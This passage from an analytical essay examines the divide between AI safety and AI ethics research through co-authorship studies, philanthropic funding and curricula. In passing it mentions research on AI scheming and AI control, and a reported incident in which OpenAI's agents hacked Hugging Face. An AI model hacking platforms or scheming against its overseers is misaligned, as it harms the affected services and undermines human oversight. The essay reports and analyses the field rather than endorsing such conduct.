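Roytburg and Miller's percentages rule out the last option. For every 100 links between safety and ethics, a figure of 73.5 per cent implies about 277 links within safety, and 68.2 per cent implies about 214 within ethics. Together, that is 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, which matches the overall figure they report. The figures fit together only if the calculation used two groups. They must either have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side, and their description of the method leaves unclear which they did. Either way, the overall figure is good evidence that specialists in each area mostly work with one another, but it does not show that the field as a whole consists of two closed groups.

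The 51 per cent figure also does not show that half of these researchers connect safety and ethics, because a single keyword can make a paper, and so its authors, count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled papers using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", words that a fairness researcher could use in an abstract. The ethics list includes "machine ethics", which assigns one of the five lineages to ethics in advance. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords produced false positives at rates of 41.3 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. Roytburg and Miller then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, but the remaining papers kept their keyword labels.

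Their other headline finding is that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. The table behind it, however, covers authors rather than papers. Of the shortest co-author chains linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, 88.1 per cent pass through the 5 per cent of authors with the most links. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the share was still 86.4 per cent. Well-connected people sit on most of the chains in this network whoever is at the ends, so the dependence on a few authors has little to do with the divide.

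Within five links, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, fewer than the 21.5 per cent that shuffled labels would produce. The figure is 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, so two ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected at that distance than one researcher from each field. Within three links the order reverses, with 2.3 per cent of ethics pairs connected and 1.8 per cent of safety–ethics pairs. The ethics researchers look more like a loose collection of small groups than a closed camp.

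### What they write about each other

Researchers can read and answer each other's work without writing a paper together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this kind of contact in their 2026 map of 3,555 papers. The ethics papers are everything from two conferences, FAccT and the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. The safety papers are Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier collection plus work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

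A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two. The map counts a score below 3 as low. By this standard, 95.4 per cent of papers score low on both, a result that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement. The other 163 papers fall into three groups:

- Compartmentalised coexistence (72 papers) puts the two sets of concerns side by side without examining the tensions between them.
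- Critical bridging (59) works through the disagreements and looks for problems the fields can share.
- Radical confrontation (32) rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem.

About 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field at all.

"Disengagement" is a loaded word for the first result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show whether anyone refused. A paper on teaching a simulated robot to avoid walls counts as disengaged even if its authors had no reason to discuss discrimination. Most papers in any two neighbouring specialities might score just as low, but the map includes no such pair for comparison. The ethics half also omits papers from general AI conferences, where nearly all the safety papers appear. *Whose Safety?* finds about two thirds of ethics papers at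 those conferences.

The scores required a good deal of judgement. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample by hand, agreement was modest at first. It improved after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them, so the final agreement is not fully independent of the model.

The few bridging papers show where the fields meet. Around 30 per cent of them deal with moral reasoning, and around 25 per cent with learning people's preferences from their judgments or behaviour. Each topic accounts for about 10 per cent of disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper takes a method from safety research, such as training a model on written principles, and examines whose values it should embody. None of the 59 is about robustness to attacks or unfamiliar data, the largest body of work in the safety half. The engineering lineage has produced many of the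 papers that people count as AI safety, but few of those that connect it with ethics.

In a 2026 study, Bo and colleagues collected 93 survey responses from researchers and conducted 17 interviews. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one of four areas: technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research. Someone who combined technical work with governance could be among the 77 while working only on safety. Technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines.

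The survey also asked people to rate four risks. The groups largely agreed on how serious each one was, and they rated biased decisions and human extinction among the more serious. In the interviews, researchers described shared goals but different methods. One said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and that the difficulty was finding the right people to work with. Cost is another obstacle to combining methods. One researcher had to abandon a $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000.

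Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the two fields together. People who think the fields are incompatible would be less likely to attend, so the agreement about risks may not extend to everyone else. Even there, one interviewee thought the attempt to bridge them "didn't quite work this year".

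The co-authorship study, the map and the interviews all show that joint work is uncommon and that technical specialists tend to stay together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the gap as a "responsible AI divide", but the people Bo and colleagues interviewed mostly saw those on the other side as colleagues they had trouble reaching. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and the interviews support this. The small number of openly hostile papers also supports it, though researchers may be politer in conference papers than elsewhere. Gebru, for example, made her case against effective altruism's brand of AI safety in a *Wired* article, which none of these studies would have counted.

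## Whether the lineages compete for money and attention

Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together and tend to have different donors. Gebru and other critics argue that rich people's fear of extinction has drawn money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some of those who fear extinction make the opposite complaint. Grants are a good place to start checking these claims, because most funders publish them.

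### The early grants

Machine ethics received one of the first large grants. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research gave a group of universities $7.5 million over five years to study how robots might tell right from wrong. One of the researchers, Selmer Bringsjord, wanted formal proofs that a robot would behave well.

Elon Musk's $10 million followed in January 2015, just after the Puerto Rico conference. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised, announced that most of it would pay for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that nearly 300 teams applied and that 37 would share about $7 million. A project at MIRI was about keeping superintelligent machines aligned with human values. Others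 dealt with human control of weapons, the economic effects of AI, and systems that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich's project addressed a robustness problem, how to make programs notice situations their designers never anticipated. None of the projects Kumar describes was about discrimination.

Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of that money. The grantmaker, which mainly gave away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy's staff worked closely with the institute while proposals came in and reviewers judged them.

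In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell's other support at the time was about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency), and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a second grant of $11,955,246, also over five years, which raised the yearly amount from about $1.1 million to $2.4 million.

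Fairness researchers also had donors. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others created a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI. One of its two academic homes was the MIT Media Lab, where Joy Buolamwini was studying face-analysis software. The fund was almost four times as large as the sum Musk's 37 teams had shared. Two months later, Open Philanthropy announced a slightly larger sum, $30 million over three years, for OpenAI, then a non-profit.

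The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran similar programmes for fairness and safety. In 2019 it joined with Amazon to offer up to $20 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. In 2023 it joined with Open Philanthropy to offer up to $20 million for "safe learning-enabled systems", and wanted researchers to support their safety claims with proofs or strong experimental evidence. The NSF and Amazon had set the three-year limit on the fairness programme at the start, so the sequence doesn't show that safety pushed fairness out.

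Both programmes were small beside the money that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX seemed to offer. Its Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed $132 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes by the end of June. FTX went bankrupt that November. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that charities had counted on promised grants that never came, and that some had to return money. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

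### The gap since 2024

Private money for AI safety has since grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that people cannot trust, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

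Other funders of technical safety spend far less. Schmidt Sciences, a charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 projects in early 2025. That July the UK's AI Security Institute, with partners including Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, opened a £15 million fund for alignment research. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

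On the other side, ten American foundations formed a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, announced that they would spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Their idea of security covers driverless cars and automated credit decisions, so it includes much of what fairness researchers and safety engineers do.

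Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first grants from the coalition's shared fund. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, where Heidy Khlaaf works, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded in 2021. Another $3 million went to a project led by Data & Society on how communities can influence the use of AI, and the coalition set aside $10 million for an open competition.

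The table pairs funding of the same kind.

| Kind of funding | AI safety | Fairness and related work |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a research institute | Russell's centre: $5.6 million over five years (2016) | DAIR: $3.7 million (2021) |
| An early fund with several donors | Musk and Open Philanthropy: about $7 million (2015) | Knight, Omidyar, Hoffman and others: $27 million (2017) |
| An NSF programme with a private partner | With Open Philanthropy: up to $20 million (2023) | With Amazon: up to $20 million (2019) |
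| A leading private source, per year | Coefficient: $351 million (2025), over $1 billion expected (2026) | Humanity AI: about $100 million (from 2025) |

Before 2024, fairness researchers could match or nearly match safety researchers in several kinds of funding, but they no longer can. Coefficient's commitments in 2025 were about three and a half times Humanity AI's yearly rate, and in 2026 they will be about ten times that rate.

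The yearly totals are also the hardest to compare. Humanity AI's members fund journalism and the protection of artists as well as research on AI's harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that each member must make grants in at least one of the five areas, so a foundation could support education alone. Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* says members will make some grants on their own and others from the shared fund, so some of the $500 million may be money they would have spent anyway. Coefficient counts a grant when it commits the money, although some grants last for years. But even if only half of its 2026 commitments were for work that year, they would be five times Humanity AI's yearly rate.

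Some lineages hardly appear in these figures. Aircraft makers, regulators and armed forces pay for much of safety engineering as part of other work, and few would report it as AI safety. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is an exception. No grant programme seems to exist for Wiener's ideas about purpose. AI companies also pay their own safety staff, and outsiders rarely learn how much.

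### Money made from AI

The largest pledges now come from people and organisations that own shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. Its giving has since sped up. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

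Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for AI safety. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, divides the foundation's work into disease research, jobs, communities and "AI resilience", which covers children's use of AI, defence against epidemics and the safety of AI models. An earlier promise of $25 billion covers both disease and resilience, and Taylor doesn't say how the foundation will split it. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American non-profits that will share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each, to explore uses of AI in social services, the arts and local news. The foundation lets them choose any company's tools, or none.

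Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer valued the same promise at $37.8 billion. The pledge roughly tripled in value because the shares did, and it could shrink just as fast. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

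In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approved. The board may add 2 per cent each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion. If the company's value then rose to $1.5 trillion, the fund could hold 7 per cent, or $105 billion, more than double its starting value. Whoever runs the fund will therefore have a strong reason to want Anthropic to grow.

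Much of the money may go elsewhere. Anthropic's main example of how the fund could be used is to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Fortune (2026) presented the founders' pledge as a response to inequality. Pollard quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on the chance to reduce extreme poverty and finds that global health and animal welfare charities are also preparing for the money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, expects $40 billion a year but stresses that this depends on two companies' stock-market listings.

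### Whether origin stories steer the money

None of these funders cites the founding of AI safety as a reason for a grant. Musk's stated reason in 2015 was that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important". The petition he had in mind was persuasive because of its signatories' standing at the time, and it would have been just as persuasive if nobody had heard of Wiener or Good.

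When Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre, it drew on the history of other fields. Its staff had been studying how donors help new fields grow, and had the impression that successful donors very often create academic centres. They hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would attract researchers and secure a place for AI safety work within machine learning. In terms of the four senses of founding, they were deliberately building an institution. They forecast a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

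The donors also thought Russell was more focused on the dangers of advanced AI, "particularly the specific risks we are most focused on", than any academic of similar standing they knew. They had already decided which dangers mattered most and looked for a respected scientist who agreed, which explains the grant better than any story about the past would.

Coefficient's explanation for moving faster in 2026 is also about the future. The head of its AI work writes that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, that new donors may soon appear, and that organisations need time to grow before then. In something close to an origin story, the same writer praises three colleagues, including Luke Muehlhauser, for working on these problems "well before the rest of the world caught up", and says that people who expected powerful AI soon look increasingly correct. This treats having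 warned early as a reason to trust someone's judgment now. Muehlhauser, who compiled the 2012 timeline of early ideas, now helps choose which organisations get tens of millions of dollars.

Funders' rules for applicants show their differences more clearly than their speeches do. Coefficient's call for work on AI governance, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, requires applicants to explain how their project would help reduce risks such as "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI". According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, Humanity AI's open competition will favour organisations led by and accountable to the communities closest to AI's effects. Coefficient therefore selects projects by the risk they address, while Humanity AI selects them by who is doing the work. A mathematician with a promising theory of shutdown buttons would probably do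 badly in Humanity AI's competition, and a tenants' group fighting a screening program would do badly in Coefficient's, whatever either believed about the origins of AI safety.

There is no sign in donors' published reasons that origin stories steer money. No donor reports changing its grants after revising its account of the past, or rejecting an applicant because of the applicant's lineage. Holden Karnofsky knew the Singularity Institute's history well in 2012 and found its arguments unconvincing. By 2016, as head of Open Philanthropy, he had changed his mind about the danger and made it a priority, though the institute's history was the same. FTX's Future Fund went further in tying its funding to estimates of risk. In 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates about AI.

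Company interests are a more worrying explanation. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because its staff serve Anthropic's interests. The ties are real. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. Transformer quotes him in favour of measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and suggests that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI will probably see little of the employees' money. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.)

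A refusal to fund protests doesn't prove the accusation, since a grantmaker could simply doubt that protests work. Coefficient also pays for work that embarrasses AI companies. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor, and a harder test will come when an organisation that depends on Anthropic shareholders has to publish something damaging about Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI models, accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does take money from large AI companies. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees.

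Political opposition has probably done more than warnings about extinction to reduce public funding for fairness research in the United States. In April 2025 the NSF began to cancel grants on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation because the Trump administration objected to those subjects, not because it ranked alignment above them.

### The distraction argument and its mirror image

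*Nature* made the distraction argument in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that such talk suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harm AI is already doing. The argument combines several claims, any of which could be true while the others were false. A newspaper that leads with extinction has less space for a story about faulty benefits software, and a parliament has limited time for debate. A company can deflect questions about its present product by discussing a future one. A donor who spends a dollar on alignment can't spend it on an audit.

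The opposite complaint is that present harms distract people from a catastrophe. David Krueger says this worry helped popularise the term "AI existential safety". Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within a decade will naturally resent a safety budget spent on making chatbots polite. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, made the same kind of argument against science fiction when a new *Terminator* film opened in 2015. He said the danger of its story was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

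People on both sides can reply that worries about AI may support each other. A voter who learns that a company hid a biased product may also doubt its assurances about dangerous ones, and an inspector who can demand test results can ask about both. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 is some evidence for this. It came five months after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a well-publicised statement on extinction. The order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests and told agencies to deal with discrimination by algorithms in housing, benefits and criminal justice. Talk of extinction did not keep discrimination out of the order, though nobody can say what the order would have included if there had been less of that talk.

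### Experiments and polls

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument that concerns the public. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its possible benefits, and then rated how worried they were about various dangers.

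Reading catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is evidence against the claim that extinction talk distracts people from those harms. In every condition, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

A finding of no effect is informative only if the study could have detected one. A comparison of two groups of 900 people would usually detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, or around an eighth of a point on a typical five-point scale. With 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi could have detected a fairly small fall in concern about present harms. That concern also started high, so it had plenty of room to fall.

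The study is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about discrimination, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, because participants read a few and answered straight away. They could also rate every danger highly, since a high rating for one didn't require a lower rating for another. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

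*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives some support to the reverse claim. It tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act. Messages about risks to jobs and children showed the most potential, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate rapid growth, and cannot easily connect extinction to their own lives. A campaigner who follows this advice will talk about children, which may build support for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, or may lead only to a law about children.

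The Ford Foundation cites a Pew Research survey from June 2025 in which half of US adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In other Pew research, 55 per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Both questions were about daily life, so they do not measure how many people worry about extinction.

Together these results make the distraction argument look doubtful as a claim about public opinion. If worries about AI do compete for the public's concern, present harms get more of it. But the polls cannot show whether one worry strengthens the other, because they record what people think but not why.

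### Why public concern doesn't settle the question about budgets

Funders can become more concerned about two problems at once, but with a fixed budget they can give more to one only by giving less to the other. Suppose a foundation has $10 million a year for AI and gives $6 million to audits and $4 million to alignment. Alarming news makes its trustees more worried about both discrimination and extinction, and they move $2 million from audits to alignment. A survey of the trustees would show more concern about discrimination, even though funding for audits had fallen by a third.

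A few people also decide where most of the money goes. Coefficient acknowledged in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. A survey of 10,800 members of the public provides very little evidence about Moskovitz and Tuna, or about seven founders with $112 billion.

Whether the lineages compete for money depends on what their donors would otherwise have funded, and for the largest donor that was probably not fairness research. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including global health and farm animals, so money it moves into alignment is more likely to come from malaria or chicken welfare than from audits of risk scores. The Ford and MacArthur foundations would be very unlikely to have spent their Humanity AI money on research on shutdown buttons. The collapse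 of FTX is a rough test of this. AI safety suddenly lost one of its richest donors and fairness researchers gained nothing, though the comparison is imperfect because FTX's creditors had first claim on the money.

Direct competition is more likely where one organisation pays for both kinds of work. The OpenAI Foundation has put children's safety, epidemics and model safety under one heading, so more for one may mean less for another. Government research agencies and the AI companies that Lazar and Nelson criticised face the same choice. Coefficient has also begun to fund work on present concerns, on a small scale. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient's call for $10 million to $30 million of work on AI and health, with particular attention to poorer countries. That is 1 to 3 per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in the same year.

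Large grants can also make hiring harder for groups that never applied for them. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for top researchers. A young computer scientist who could work on either fairness or alignment may then find that alignment pays much more. An institute with $500,000 from Humanity AI would have to match that salary or go without the researcher, even if its own donors never cut its budget.

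## How origin stories enter training, research agendas and public institutions

A young computer scientist choosing between fairness and alignment research has often met one of them first, in a course, a student group or an online forum. Origin stories could affect that choice. A teacher who believes AI safety began with Yudkowsky and Bostrom may put them at the top of a reading list. Students who enjoy the readings apply for fellowships, where mentors may favour applicants who know the same material. The fellows write papers about problems their mentors consider important, for venues their mentors read. Some later join companies or government agencies and help write job descriptions and official mandates.

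Every step also has simpler explanations. A teacher may assign Bostrom because he argues clearly, and an agency may hire a former fellow because she is good at testing models. An origin story causes a choice only if people would have chosen differently had they believed another story. People may instead use the story to justify a choice they had already made.

### How people join the community

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues studied part of this route in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to an abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where they worked, they examined four sites: web forums and careers advice, forecasting,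 safety research, and prize competitions.

Activities at these sites can reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that human-level AI is five years away makes a six-year doctorate look too slow, so a careers adviser may recommend a short fellowship instead. The fellow posts results on a forum whose readers take the forecast seriously, and a donor offers a prize for work on the questions the forecast raises.

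Ahmed and colleagues begin with an invented student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and then realises that the same community is influencing companies, universities and governments. The example therefore cannot show how often this happens.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work of Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography, a close study of how a group lives and works, based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. It credits them with identifying close networks and shared jargon as sources of the AI safety community's influence, and with noticing how much its members rely on trust and reputation. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study cannot show whether these habits are unusual. Fairness researchers also have favourite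 conferences, shared jargon and friends who review their papers.

Ahmed told Hendrix in an interview that she began the study in 2022, when FTX's money was reaching the community, to learn how outsiders came into it. Two groups she described did not need an origin story to join. Some computer science professors took grants that freed them from a term's teaching and did not look into the donor's beliefs. Other people wore effective altruism merchandise and told her that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

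### Ancestors in two curricula

Much of the teaching outside universities can be traced to BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to Reynolds (2023) in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, according to the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course. TAISI (2025), a student fellowship in Toronto, acknowledges that its curriculum is almost a copy of BlueDot's. At Berkeley, the student group BASIS adapted its policy syllabus from one by Harvard's student group. One editor's choice of readings can therefore reach students in several cities.

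These courses state their limits openly. AI Safety Fundamentals tells applicants to its *AI Alignment Fast-Track* that the course focuses on catastrophic risks from future systems and does not cover every risk and ethical concern. That boundary depends on the size of the harm, and accepting it doesn't require any belief about the field's history.

*AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has an eight-week outline that names no authors. The outline covers subjects including reward misspecification, deception, power-seeking, interpretability, export controls and careers.

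*Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543* (Kuipers, 2026) lists the readings for a University of Michigan course on ethics for AI and robotics. The table counts the people Kuipers credits with writing required readings in the classes closest to the five lineages.

| Lineage | MAIA | Kuipers |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | 0 | 0 |
| Machine ethics | 0 | 2 (Awad, Kuipers) |
| Safety engineering | 0 | 2 (Koopman, Widen) |
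| Fairness and accountability | 0 | 5 (Buolamwini, Gebru, Obermeyer, Chouldechova, Kleinberg) |
| Existential risk | 0 | 2 (Vinge, Russell) |

Most of these eleven are contemporaries. If an ancestor's assigned work must be more than twenty years old, only Vinge qualifies, with his essay on the Singularity. Wiener, Good, Moor, Leveson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not appear.

The comparison is uneven because MAIA published an outline and Kuipers published a reading list. MAIA's participants read something each week, and a fuller document would name who wrote it. Still, the outline illustrates how students can learn a lineage's problems without its history. It lists instrumental convergence, Omohundro and Bostrom's argument for expecting machines to seek power. A student can find the argument convincing and choose a career because of it without hearing who made it first.

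Kuipers puts Vinge and Russell in a class called "AI Safety and Existential Threats", within a unit on safety and autonomous vehicles. A separate unit, "Bias and Fairness", covers discrimination. Students will meet all these concerns but may come away thinking that only some belong to AI safety. The old division between lineages may have influenced this arrangement, though a teacher could also group the classes this way for convenience.

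Another ethics course, on ethics and technology at Stanford, has an explicit origin story in its description. The description places the course in a "long history of ethics and CS at Stanford" that began in the 1980s, when the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum taught the subject. Nissenbaum later co-wrote *Bias in Computer Systems*. According to the same description, the content will reflect the latest technology, so the history mainly justifies the course after the fact by giving it a respectable pedigree.

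A course can also teach the history of AI without giving AI safety an origin story. Fleischmann's *Ethics of AI* assigns readings on Charles Babbage's calculating engines, the Dartmouth conference and the chess computer Deep Blue, which are milestones in building AI. Students also study Kant, Confucian thought and the ethics of care.

### The field's distance from universities

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* begins its account of alignment with Yudkowsky. It reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings, including a work of Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping them decide to join the field. This is good evidence that a founder shaped people's careers, but not that an origin story did, because his writings could have persuaded these researchers even if they thought Wiener had founded the field.

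Readers also draw different conclusions from such writings. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the same "doomer" canon inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI and later motivated an attack that the protest group PauseAI condemned.

The essay on insularity is mainly about what happened after the community built its own forums, training programmes and funding. Researchers can now train, find a grant and publish without leaving the community. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must gain the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

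These habits cause problems. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic venues and reinvent existing methods. A group of critics compares research on AI scheming with the ape-language experiments of the 1970s, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. The critics want stronger evidence because they take scheming seriously.

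Some insiders agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The mistakes they mentioned most often included being too insular, relying too heavily on theory and putting people off with extreme views. The interviewer tried to include people from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised, but none was available.

The best defence of this independence is that universities did not want the work. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Such academics were unlikely to approve a grant or a doctoral thesis on shutdown buttons for AI. Private donors and independent institutes let a small group pursue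 the subject for years before it became fashionable.

The defence is strong for the 2000s, although universities were never completely closed to the subject, since Bostrom's institute was at Oxford. The defence is weaker today. Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025, as its head teaching assistant recounts in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, and Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

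Researchers now give other reasons for staying apart. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. These reasons are practical and do not depend on who founded the field or on researchers' early rejection.

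The community's critics have used the same defence. Ahmed and colleagues published their study in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on power in AI. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that several of the papers had been hard to publish because reviewers at computing venues thought them too negative or too general about people in the field. The contributors therefore reviewed one another's work. This helped get an unfashionable argument published, but it also meant that people who shared a concern judged each other's evidence, which is what the critics object to in AI safety.

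Independence protects ideas that outsiders dislike, whether good or bad, so it needs some other check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then test the researchers' claims.

### How research directions changed

A genealogy of research directions posted on LessWrong in 2026 suggests that the founders' own subjects lost their place in research agendas. They should have kept it if the founders' story controlled those agendas. The genealogy covers 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, and sorts them into 18 directions. Each entry has a source and a rating of the compiler's confidence. Keyword counts of preprints provide a second measure.

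Philosophy, strategy and the theory of ideal agents account for 67 per cent of events from 2005 to 2013 and 6 per cent of those from 2024 onwards, while technical work on real systems rises to about 60 per cent. The first period contains only nine events, so 67 per cent is six events. If the later share refers to the 82 events in that period that were not about money, 6 per cent is about five. On that count, the number of events on the older subjects barely fell, and their share dropped because there were many more events on other subjects.

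The counts also reflect how the compiler searched. The compiler warns that the searches were much more detailed for recent years than for early ones, and that explanations of why the field changed are open to dispute. The compiler wanted to replace the "neat story" in which a few philosophers raised the first concerns, but the table begins with the opening of Bostrom's institute. It therefore leaves out Wiener, the software agents of Weld and Etzioni, and the 2004 machine ethics workshop. The data can show how one lineage changed after 2005, but not that the field began with it.

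The genealogy is more useful for understanding how research directions end. Some fade, as the theory of ideal agents did. Others succeed so well that people stop calling them safety research. Preprints on training models from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 by the compiler's keyword count, which included newer variants of the method. AI companies now use these methods to make ordinary products. A history limited to papers labelled "safety" would miss much of this work.

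Researchers moved to language models when the models became good enough to study, and theories about ideal agents were less useful to people who had a working system to examine. Origin stories seem to have had little to do with this change.

### Two institutes drop "safety"

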